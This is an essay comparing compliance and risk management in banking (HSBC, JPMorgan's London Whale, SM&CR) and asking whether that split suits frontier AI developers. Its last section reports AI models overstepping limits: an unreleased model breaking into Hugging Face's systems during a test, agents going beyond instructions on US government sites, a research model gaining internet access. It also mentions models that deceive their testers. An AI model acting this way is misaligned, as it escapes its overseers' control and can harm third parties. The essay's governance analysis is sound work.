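Other measures still showed trouble. From January to April, the Chief Investment Office broke its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. In early March, a model estimated losses of $6.3 billion in a very bad year. The office's senior market risk officer thought such numbers looked like "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, but the estimate should have led someone to stop the trading. Ina Drew, who ran the office, did not stop it until March 23.

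Most of these limits applied to the office as a whole. JPMorgan had not capped the size of this portfolio or of its main positions, much as UBS had no cap on most of its mortgage investments five years earlier.

### Prices that hid the losses

The traders also understated their losses. Dealers in credit default swaps quote one price for buying and another for selling, and the office had normally valued its positions near the middle. From late January, the traders increasingly used whichever end of the range was better for them. If dealers in the earlier example quoted 1.18 and 1.22 percent, valuing the position at 1.18 instead of 1.2 would hide about $50 million of losses. By March 16 the traders had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but the figure would have been $593 million at the middle prices.

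Accounting rules allow some judgment about where a fair price falls within the range, so the staff who checked the traders' valuations accepted most of them. The discrepancy became obvious when other banks calculated much higher figures than JPMorgan had for the collateral it owed them. In July 2012 JPMorgan cut its reported profit for the first quarter by $459 million. American prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017, so no court decided whether they had meant to deceive anyone.

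The OCC also supervised JPMorgan's main bank. For several months, JPMorgan did not send it some of the usual reports on profits and valuations. But the OCC did receive notices of the broken limits and the new model in early 2012, and asked few questions about them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in the office much earlier and planned examinations for 2008 and 2010. It did not discuss those risks with the OCC, according to findings by the Federal Reserve's inspector general quoted by beSpacific.

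In 2013 JPMorgan paid about $1 billion in penalties to five authorities:

| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million | Unsafe or unsound practices |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million | Poor risk management and oversight |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | $200 million | Misstated results and weak controls over valuation |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | £137.6 million (about $220 million) | Poor controls, and misleading the regulator |
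| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | $100 million | Reckless trading that could distort prices |

### What JPMorgan found about itself

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's judgment, execution and escalation "poor" and found that scrutiny of the office had not kept up with the increasing complexity of its trades. In its full report in January 2013, the task force added that the office had too few risk managers and that they were not independent enough. The office's risk committee had met only three times in 2011, and nobody from outside the office normally attended.

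Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, criticized the task force because JPMorgan's own employees had run it. He pointed to a passage in which they said their views of Dimon, their boss, were consistent with Dimon's own conclusions about himself. But the report did hold Dimon partly responsible, and the Senate investigators, though harsher on the bank, described the trades and the controls in much the same way. The bank's regulators also seem to have largely agreed with the task force's remedies. JPMorgan Chase noted that many of the actions in the orders it accepted from the OCC and the Federal Reserve in January 2013 matched the task force's recommendations.

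### Which function could have stopped each failure

The usual labels do describe the costs fairly well. HSBC's main costs were its penalties and the repair of its controls, while JPMorgan's penalties added only about a sixth to what it had already lost on the trades. The labels are less useful for explaining how each failure happened:

| Mistake | Who was best placed to stop it | What they lacked |
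|---|---|---|
| HSBC rated Mexico as low risk | Compliance officers in the American bank | Information from Mexico, and anyone to check the rating |
| HSBC left alerts unread | Senior managers, who set the compliance budget | Willingness to spend the money |
| HSBC removed names from payments | The group's compliance officers in London | Authority over HSBC's other companies |
| JPMorgan's traders kept buying after breaking limits | Risk managers in the Chief Investment Office | Independence and rank |
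| JPMorgan approved a faulty model | The bank's model reviewers | Thorough testing |
| JPMorgan's traders chose favorable prices | Finance staff who checked valuations | Skepticism, and probably staff |
| JPMorgan left reports out of what it sent the OCC | Compliance officers or lawyers | Probably any knowledge of what was missing |

HSBC's first mistake was a bad estimate of risk, although compliance officers made it. No law specified which risk class Mexico belonged in. The officers had to weigh evidence about drug traffickers, cash smuggling and the quality of a bank they had never supervised, much as a credit analyst does when rating a country's debt. A risk manager who saw that HSBC Mexico was shipping more dollars than its larger competitors might have asked why, just as managers at Barings should have asked how a low-risk business could earn so much.

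A better rating alone is less likely to have stopped the laundering. Monitoring the Mexican transfers would have produced many more alerts for a department that was already falling behind. The American bank would also have needed hundreds more investigators, and Wind's experience suggests that managers would not have paid for them until the authorities forced them to.

The sanctions violations fit the usual description of a compliance failure much better. The compliance officers understood the rule, knew that colleagues were hiding names from the American bank, and objected in writing. They needed the power to stop the payments, not a model or an estimate of probability. Putting them in the risk department would have helped only if the chief risk officer had that power and was willing to use it against profitable clients.

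At JPMorgan, risk managers had the best chance to prevent the loss. The portfolio broke the bank's VaR limit in mid-January, before it tripled in size. If Hogan and Dimon had made the traders reduce their positions then, the bank would probably have lost several hundred million dollars instead of billions. They raised the limit instead, on the understanding that a better model was coming, so the limit did little to restrain the traders.

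Compliance officers had no reason to object to the position in January, because holding it was legal. The valuations gave them a possible reason in February and March. If someone had insisted on middle prices and told Drew the true losses a few weeks earlier, she might have stopped the trading before the final purchases. But most of the position was in place by mid-March, and much of the later loss would have happened anyway. The staff who checked the prices worked in the finance department, so even a perfect division between risk and compliance would have left this task outside both functions.

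At both banks, some of the people responsible for control saw a warning before most of the damage was done. Wind knew she had too few staff, Bagley's department knew about the missing names, and JPMorgan's risk managers received daily reports of broken limits. This is probably the best argument that authority mattered more than where the banks drew the line between functions. But a powerful compliance officer who believed Mexico was low risk would still have left the transfers unmonitored, and a powerful risk manager who trusted the new model would still have thought the portfolio was within its limit.

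### The limits of two cases

Both cases are famous because they went badly. Other banks may have had equally weak compliance officers or risk managers and avoided a scandal, by luck or because their business managers were careful. Without evidence from those banks, nobody can say how much the weaknesses at HSBC and JPMorgan raised the chance of failure. The cases also cannot show whether one combined department would have done better than two, since neither bank tried both arrangements under the same conditions.

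The evidence has gaps too. HSBC negotiated its statement of facts with prosecutors and promised not to contradict it in public. The statement is therefore good evidence of what HSBC did, but it may leave out explanations that suited neither side. Senate investigators could question JPMorgan's executives in New York, but the main traders in London declined to speak to them.

### What later monitoring of HSBC found

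HSBC's settlement was closer to a test because an outside monitor, the former prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, observed the bank after it rebuilt its compliance function. He began work in 2013. In 2015 the Department of Justice told the court that he had found progress but thought it too slow, particularly on technology and corporate culture. Some managers in the American investment banking business had resisted criticism from internal auditors. In 2016 he had significant concerns about the pace of the work and had found instances of possible financial crime.

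The agreement still expired on schedule in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charges. An appeals court had ruled in July that the monitor's first full report could stay secret, so outsiders had to rely mostly on summaries from the bank and the government.

In December 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in how its UK bank had monitored transactions from 2010 to 2018. The bank had not properly tested the rules and thresholds in its software, or made sure the data going into it were complete and accurate. As a result, some of the software missed suspicious payments, even though for most of that period HSBC had a larger compliance department with more authority, and Cherkasky was checking its work for more than four of those years.

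## Conduct risk and personal accountability

Some banking scandals did great harm that neither compliance officers nor risk managers were clearly responsible for preventing. British banks sold insurance that was useless to many buyers, and traders at several international banks manipulated interest rates that no regulator supervised. Supervisors came to call the danger of such harm "conduct risk". The UK and Australia also began to hold named executives responsible for the parts of a bank they ran.

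### Useless insurance and rigged rates

Payment protection insurance was supposed to cover borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Banks sold it with loans and credit cards, often to people who did not know they had bought it or who could not claim on it, such as the self-employed. British banks and other lenders paid customers more than £38 billion in compensation.

A risk manager who looked only at the bank's own figures would have seen a very profitable product with few claims. Compliance officers had more reason to object, but the detailed sales rules did not cover everything that was wrong. In 2011 the High Court rejected the banks' argument that, if they had followed those rules, they should not have to compensate customers for breaching general principles, such as the duty to treat customers fairly.

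The interest rate called LIBOR was an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other. Suppose a trader holds a $10 billion position that gains when the three-month rate rises. If the rate rises by one hundredth of a percentage point, the trader earns an extra

0.01% × $10 billion × ¼ year = $250,000.

Traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's rate for Libor, a benchmark interest rate, to move it slightly. In Britain, submitting a rate was not a regulated activity until April 2013, so the Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied on its general principles when it fined Barclays £59.5 million in 2012. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former trader, because the judge had misdirected the jury about what made a submission dishonest. The court added that a properly directed jury could still have convicted him.

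### Whose harm counts

In 2011 the FSA described conduct risk as the risk that a firm's behavior would lead to poor outcomes for customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this work in 2013, was also concerned with harm to markets and left firms to define the term for their own business. The Basel Committee likewise expects a bank's directors and senior managers to define conduct risk. It lists three sources of past misconduct: mis-selling, violations of rules such as sanctions and tax law, and market manipulation. The European Banking Authority's guidelines for supervisors use a definition closer to that of compliance risk.

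| Term | Whose harm counts | Must the bank break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance risk (Basel Committee, 2005) | The bank's | Yes, though it may only be a code of conduct |
| Conduct risk (UK usage) | Customers' and markets' | No |
| Conduct risk (Basel Committee) | Each bank decides | Each bank decides |
| Conduct risk (European Banking Authority) | The bank's | No |

The UK usage makes the biggest difference when a bank is unlikely to be caught. In the earlier example of the savings product wrongly sold to retirees, the compliance risk is small if discovery is unlikely, but the conduct risk is the customers' full loss of $30 million.

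The Basel Committee's list is less helpful, because a bank could fill its conduct risk report with sanctions and money laundering, which its compliance officers already handle. A bank that writes its own definition can also make it narrow. A very broad definition would be no better, because it could treat any poor result for customers as poor conduct, and customers who buy shares may lose money even if the bank treated them fairly.

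Since July 2023, an FCA rule called the Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Much of what British banks used to call conduct risk has therefore become compliance risk too, because causing customers foreseeable harm may now break the Duty even if no detailed rule covers the product.

### Named senior managers

A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior British bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its work led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. The regime has three parts:

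- **Senior managers.** A regulator approves them before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together.
- **Certified staff.** The bank itself must confirm every year that certain less senior employees who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.
- **Conduct rules.** Most employees must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, make sure it complies with regulation, and delegate properly.

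The regime has separate roles for the CRO and for the person who oversees compliance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, lists them in *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2017) as Chief Risk and Compliance Oversight, with a third role for money laundering reporting. The PRA approves the CRO with the FCA's consent, while the FCA alone approves the head of compliance. Britain thus divides its regulators much as banks divide their second line, with one concerned mainly with whether a bank survives and the other with how it behaves. But one person may hold several roles, and the head of retail banking is still responsible for how the retail bank treats its customers.

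Under the law Parliament originally passed in 2013, if a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge would have been presumed responsible unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. Critics warned that this would deter good candidates or make them demand more pay, according to Mondaq's *Individual accountability*. Before the regime started, the government replaced the presumption with a "duty of responsibility", under which the regulator has to prove its case.

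### How a regulator judges reasonable steps

The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* sets out what the regulator must show under the duty of responsibility:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The senior manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

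The FCA compares the senior manager's conduct with that of a competent manager in the same role, at that time and in all the circumstances. To decide who was responsible, it looks at the statement of responsibilities and the management responsibilities map, but also at emails, minutes and how the firm worked in practice.

Suppose a British bank offers a savings account like the one described earlier, whose rate falls from 4 to 1 percent after a year. In June the bank surveys the 60,000 customers who have left their money there and finds that nearly half did not know the rate had fallen. It does nothing until the following March, when it starts sending reminders.

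No detailed rule forbids the account, so the FCA would first have to show that the bank breached the Consumer Duty. The survey would be its best evidence. It might then judge three senior managers as follows:

| Manager | What the manager did | Were these reasonable steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | Read the survey in June and waited nine months to act | Probably not, since the FCA considers how quickly managers deal with problems and how well they monitor very profitable practices |
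| Head of compliance | Warned the head of retail banking in July and the board in September | Probably yes, even though the warnings did not work |
| CRO | Saw the account's profits but never the survey | Depends on whether a competent CRO would have asked about customers |

If the bank had broken no requirement, the duty of responsibility would not apply. The FCA could still use the conduct rules, since a manager can fail to control a business effectively even if the firm has broken no other rule. It would have to show that the manager's behavior was deliberate or below a reasonable standard. It does not discipline managers simply because something went wrong in their area. Regulators seldom face a case with no broken rule, because their general rules are so broad. The PRA, for example, requires every bank to have effective risk strategies and risk management systems, so a lawful but reckless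 loan to a copper producer could count as a breach.

A case from before the regime shows how hard it is to prove that a manager acted unreasonably. The FSA tried to fine John Pottage, who ran UBS's British wealth management business, £100,000 for not ordering a full review of its controls soon enough. In 2012 a tribunal overturned the fine. The business had serious weaknesses, but he had looked into the problems he knew about, and the FSA had not shown that a reasonable chief executive would have started the full review sooner.

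The 2013 law also created a crime for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. The manager must have known of the danger and behaved far below the standard that could reasonably be expected, but need not have broken any other rule. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Nobody seems to have been prosecuted for it, which is not surprising because large banks rarely fail and many people take part in the decisions that ruin them.

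### Commonwealth Bank and the Australian regime

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, for failing to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time. Customers had made the deposits at new machines, and a coding error had kept the bank's software from reporting them. The bank later paid a penalty of A$700 million.

Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, appointed three people to find out why the Commonwealth Bank of Australia kept having problems despite its success. Their 2018 report concluded that high profits had made the bank's leaders complacent, and that the bank managed its financial risks well but neglected operational, compliance and conduct risks. It was unclear which executive was responsible for some of the most important of these neglected risks, and committees discussed problems at length without fixing them.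 The inquiry also found that the framework for operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice" and that the compliance function was immature and short of resources.

The inquiry wanted the bank to ask "should we?" as well as "can we?" when making decisions about customers. Compliance officers had described a similar distinction to Michele DeStefano between their own work and that of lawyers, but the inquiry wanted business executives to ask the question themselves. APRA also made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. It removed half the requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022, after the bank had carried out the inquiry's recommendations.

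Australia's first accountability law for bank executives took effect for the largest banks in July 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. As in Britain, executives register with regulators, and larger firms write accountability statements and maps. Under the regime, risk controls and the compliance function are separate responsibilities.

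Australian bank executives must take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would damage their bank's prudential standing, even if it breaks no rule. This covers lawful but reckless lending more directly than the British duty of responsibility does. But prudential standing concerns the bank's own soundness, and for harm to customers, executives mainly have to prevent serious breaches of specified laws. An unfair but lawful savings account that earns a steady profit could therefore fall outside both Australian duties.

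The penalties also differ. British regulators can fine and ban senior managers. Australian regulators can disqualify executives. Australian banks must also defer part of executives' bonuses for several years and reduce the bonuses of executives who fail in their duties. The Australian government considered fining executives directly for breaching these duties but dropped the idea.

### Few cases and favorable surveys

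British regulators have punished very few people under the regime. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* (2024) counted only three successful actions against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules in almost eight years:

- Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify a whistleblower (2018).
- Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, did not do enough to check that a supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system, which then locked customers out of their accounts (2023).
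- Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank, failed to control its lending to connected companies (2024).

Only the last two concerned reasonable steps, and none concerned mis-selling or market manipulation, the main scandals that led to the regime. There have been more cases since, including one in June 2025 in which a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Staley for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

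Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. The PRA set out what it had expected of him in each role. A&O Shearman concluded that responsibility for weak controls will rarely rest with one manager. Separating risk and compliance roles therefore does not guarantee that a regulator can identify one person responsible.

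A low number of cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators find misconduct hard to prove. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms that responded to its survey thought the regime had improved individual behavior. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since firms were describing their own behavior to their supervisor. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers suffered less harm because of the regime.

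### The paperwork objection

The usual criticism of personal liability is that managers protect themselves by creating records. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015), written by a lawyer before the regime began, predicted that clear statements of responsibilities would make it hard for managers to deny them, so cases would depend on whether the manager had taken reasonable steps. A manager who expects that argument has good reason to save every email and ask for another report. Financier Worldwide's *Promoting individual responsibility in banking and the potential for conflicts* warned that the rules could also set senior managers against each other and against the bank. In the savings account example, the head of compliance's best defense is a memo that incriminates the head of retail banking.

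HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 responses to a consultation, including complaints about administrative work. Large firms carried out thousands of yearly assessments of certified staff, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Firms also had to update statements of responsibilities when someone covered for an absent colleague. A small minority said that certification makes staff below senior management feel responsible, and that standards might slip without it, particularly at smaller firms.

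Records are also useful when writing them makes someone decide. A head of retail banking who has to write down why she is not sending reminders may realize that she has no good reason. Under the FCA's test, extensive records do not help a manager who read a warning and did nothing. The criticism of record-keeping seems right about annual certificates, which rarely record a decision, but much less convincing about statements of responsibilities. At Commonwealth Bank, important risks had no clear owner, and a one-page statement might have exposed that.

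### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The British government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators issued the first new rules in April 2026. Firms used to have 12 weeks to fill an unexpected vacancy with an approved manager. They now only have to apply for approval within that time, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Further changes on bullying, harassment and similar misconduct took effect on September 1, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) had reported.

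On October 22, 2026, the regulators proposed much larger changes. They would abolish formal certification for about 139,000 people, though firms would still have to check their suitability. Firms would notify the regulator of some senior appointments instead of asking for approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of what the regime costs them. The FCA acknowledged that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

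The savings are small compared with the harm the regime is meant to prevent. If another scandal cost customers as much as payment protection insurance did, the reform would stop being worthwhile once it raised the yearly chance of such a scandal by

£229.9 million ÷ £38 billion = 0.6 percentage points.

The reform looks reasonable if certificates really are a formality, since senior managers would still have a duty of responsibility and be bound by conduct rules. Replacing approval with notification is riskier, because a regulator who objected to a candidate would have to act after that person had started work.

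The government also plans to remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the law and let the regulators set their own. Responses to the October proposals are due by January 22, 2027, and the FCA hopes to put the changes into effect in the second half of that year. The changes depend partly on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had passed the House of Lords and was still before the Commons on November 27, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

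## Whether the division fits AI hazards that no rule describes

The division between compliance and risk management works in banking partly because of four things outside the two departments. Legislators and regulators write the rules that compliance officers check the bank's conduct against. Risk managers have past losses to measure. Capital absorbs the losses they fail to foresee, and supervisors examine the work of both functions. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have weaker versions of all four, but in 2026 they still had to make several decisions of the kind a bank would give to its chief risk officer.

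### Rules, data, capital and supervisors

AI developers must obey ordinary laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, and compliance officers can check that they do, much as they would in a bank. The greater worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or break into computers without anyone telling it to. Hardly any law sets a level of capability at which a developer has to stop. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. That makes such a law hard to write, because nobody can list unexpected abilities in advance the way a sanctions list names the companies a bank may not pay.

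Loss data are even scarcer. If 200 of a bank's 10,000 similar borrowers defaulted last year, a risk manager can put the chance of default at about 2 percent, give or take 0.3 points. Suppose an AI developer has released 20 powerful models and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if each release had carried a 13.9 percent chance of one, the developer would have had a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

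(1 − 0.139)²⁰ = 5%.

By the usual statistical standard, 20 harmless releases cannot rule out a one-in-eight risk per release. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless releases. Even that calculation holds only if the next model resembles the earlier ones, and developers usually build a new model to surpass them. Developers can probably learn more from smaller incidents, which are more common, much as aviation learns from near misses.

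Capital helps a bank because most of what it owes is money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A rich company could pay for the damage, but it could not reverse the deaths. The boards' decisions also differ, because a bank's board sets its risk appetite mainly for its shareholders' money, though taxpayers may bear some of the losses, while an AI developer's board would be deciding how much risk to strangers' lives to accept.

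The nearest substitute for capital is a margin of safety. OpenAI treats the result of a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may find better ways to draw those abilities out. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Such a margin makes a mistake less likely but, unlike capital, does not cover the losses from one.

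Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from AI developers, test their models, fine them, and ask them to withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. It could therefore examine whether a developer followed its rules and whether it judged a danger well, but it has no long record of doing so. In the United States, the OCC can stop national banks from conduct that is lawful but imprudent, but no agency seems to have that general power over AI developers. In September 2026 President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

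### What bank regulators did about generative AI

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will suffer because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical models and older kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC gave the same reason in its announcement.

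Regulators did not feel able to write even nonbinding guidance for these tools, so the footnote leaves them to each bank's own risk management and governance. The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion and complained that the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The regulators plan to ask banks how they use AI.

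The guidance would not have helped much with catastrophic risks anyway, because one of its main tools is to compare a model's predictions with what later happened. That works for a credit model, which makes thousands of predictions a year, but an AI developer cannot wait for several disasters to check its estimate of their probability.

The guidance's idea of "effective challenge" transfers better. Model risk management needs this challenge from people with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how a bank organizes its risk function. An AI developer could meet this standard without copying a bank's departments, but the same people would need to have the expertise, independence, and standing.

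### Laws that make developers write their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, which thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks, and how its internal governance ensures that this happens. The law does not set the thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

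New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks and insurers. Some of AI developers' examiners may therefore have colleagues with long experience of examining control functions.

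The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into who should do what. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and suggests who could fill them:

| Role in the EU code | Who could fill it | Equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | First line |
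| Support and monitoring | A CRO or similar executive who does not also run research or product development | Risk management, in the second line |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Third line |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |

The code clearly borrows from the three lines of defense but gives compliance officers no separate role. This is a little odd, because much of the work under all three laws will be checking whether a developer did what it said it would do.

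Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60 percent. A compliance officer can check that the test took place, that nobody altered the score, and that a model scoring 64 percent got the safeguards. The officer can't tell from these records whether 60 percent was the right threshold. If a model that scores 45 percent is already dangerous, the developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release it. Someone who understands biology has to notice the mistake and have enough influence to get the threshold changed.

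California's approach also gives developers a reason to promise less. A promise to run 12 tests gives a developer more ways to break the law than a promise of "appropriate" testing, just as a demanding internal code can raise a bank's compliance risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how it meets the California law and the EU code. This is separate from its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Failing to follow one of these extra practices might not violate California's law, though a regulator could perhaps call a broken public promise deceptive.

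### Schuett's three lines for AI companies

Schuett had proposed a structure for AI companies before any of these laws existed. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he assigned the lines as follows:

- **First line:** the researchers and product managers who build the models, up to the executive in charge of research or technology. They own the risks.
- **Second line:** a risk management team under a CRO, who would be the "single point of accountability" for the process, and a legal and compliance team under a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer.
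- **Third line:** an internal audit team that reports to the board.

Under this proposal, risk management leads and compliance supports it with legal advice. Schuett adds that lawyers and compliance officers belong to the second line only if they advise, and to the first line if they make the decisions that keep the company within the law.

He also distinguishes compliance audits, in which auditors compare what the company did with laws, standards or ethical principles, from risk audits, in which they look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. A developer could ask its auditors to do both, but a company that fears a $1 million penalty may find the compliance audit easier to justify.

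Schuett expects the three lines of defense to help companies notice gaps, such as a danger that two teams each think the other is handling. But he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk in any industry, and he doubts that results from other industries would apply to AI companies, because they do so much research.

His advice on safety researchers is more debatable. He thinks AI companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But a CRO recruited from a bank would know little about how a model might deceive its testers, and would depend on these researchers for every estimate. At UBS, control staff who did not challenge the traders were of little use. A safety researcher can challenge a research team on technical matters. Safety researchers often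 build the safeguards too, though, so they should not be the only people who judge whether those safeguards work.

In his later paper, Schuett focuses on internal audit, which could tell the board when a risk management practice looks good on paper but fails, and could give whistleblowers someone to contact. He accepts that it would slow a company down and that senior managers could capture it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing as much of the risk work as possible before the final training run, partly because the work is less of a burden then. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will also find it harder to conclude that it should not have built the model.

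### Who holds these posts

OpenAI has both risk management and compliance posts, under different names. Its governance framework mentions a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems, whose work is closest to risk management, as well as a chief compliance officer and a general counsel. It mentions no chief risk officer or head of internal audit. The framework divides the two jobs about as clearly as any bank has in writing, since legal and compliance reviews are supposed to ensure that "risk management functions adhere to this Framework".

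The heads of safety systems and preparedness may propose changes to the governance framework, but the legal department runs the process and determines which changes are needed. Lawyers are well placed to notice that California has amended its law, but it is less clear why they should decide whether a new discovery about AI deception calls for another threshold.

In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post of responsible scaling officer, which the company's safety policy had created. The Basel Committee would not want a bank's CRO to hold a second post like chief science officer, and the EU code also bars its executive for support and monitoring from running research. Few outsiders could have matched Kaplan's expertise or standing, so the arrangement had two of the three qualities needed for effective challenge, but it lacked the third,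 independence. Google DeepMind has relied more on committees, including one on the safety of very advanced AI under its co-founder Shane Legg.

Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have long had internal auditors and risk managers. In 2022 Schuett found that these teams focused mostly on risks to the company, such as lawsuits, and that smaller AI laboratories usually had neither kind of team.

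### Astra and the Critical threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI published a version of its *Preparedness Framework* with two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

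Sixteen months later, OpenAI faced a test of this commitment with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and slowed its work on the model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

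The threshold seems to have worked as a good risk limit should, since OpenAI had written it down before knowing which model would reach it and acted without waiting for proof. But how much OpenAI had to do was a matter of judgment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point. The framework's wording is looser, since a company might "sufficiently minimize" a risk without stopping. A compliance officer could confirm that OpenAI had treated Astra as a possible Critical model and added safeguards, but not that the safeguards were sufficient.

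OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. This was reasonable, because most of the text dated from December 2023 and another unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. A threshold cannot help if the developer wrongly believes that a model is far below it.

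An AI company that can rewrite its thresholds when a model approaches them could also relax them. In January 2012, JPMorgan raised a risk limit that its traders had already broken, expecting a better risk model to arrive. OpenAI's first changes instead tightened its rules by making monitoring mandatory for its more capable models, which takes about 20 percent more computing power.

### The September pause

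OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from late September 2026 until October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Shortly before news of the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. One agent had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

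No outside rule appears to have required the pause. OpenAI's governance framework mostly covers released models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases". The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon. Outsiders could not check whether it had met that condition. By contrast, when a supervisor orders a bank to stop a business, the supervisor also decides when the bank has fixed the problem.

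Developers did not necessarily agree about when to pause. After OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company could have been right about its own models. Two banks that disagreed about the risk of lending to copper producers could at least compare past defaults on such loans.

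On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. This is a typical risk management decision, because persistence is useful and breaks no rule. The delay also suggests that the safety staff had real influence, though their decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published the standard it applied.

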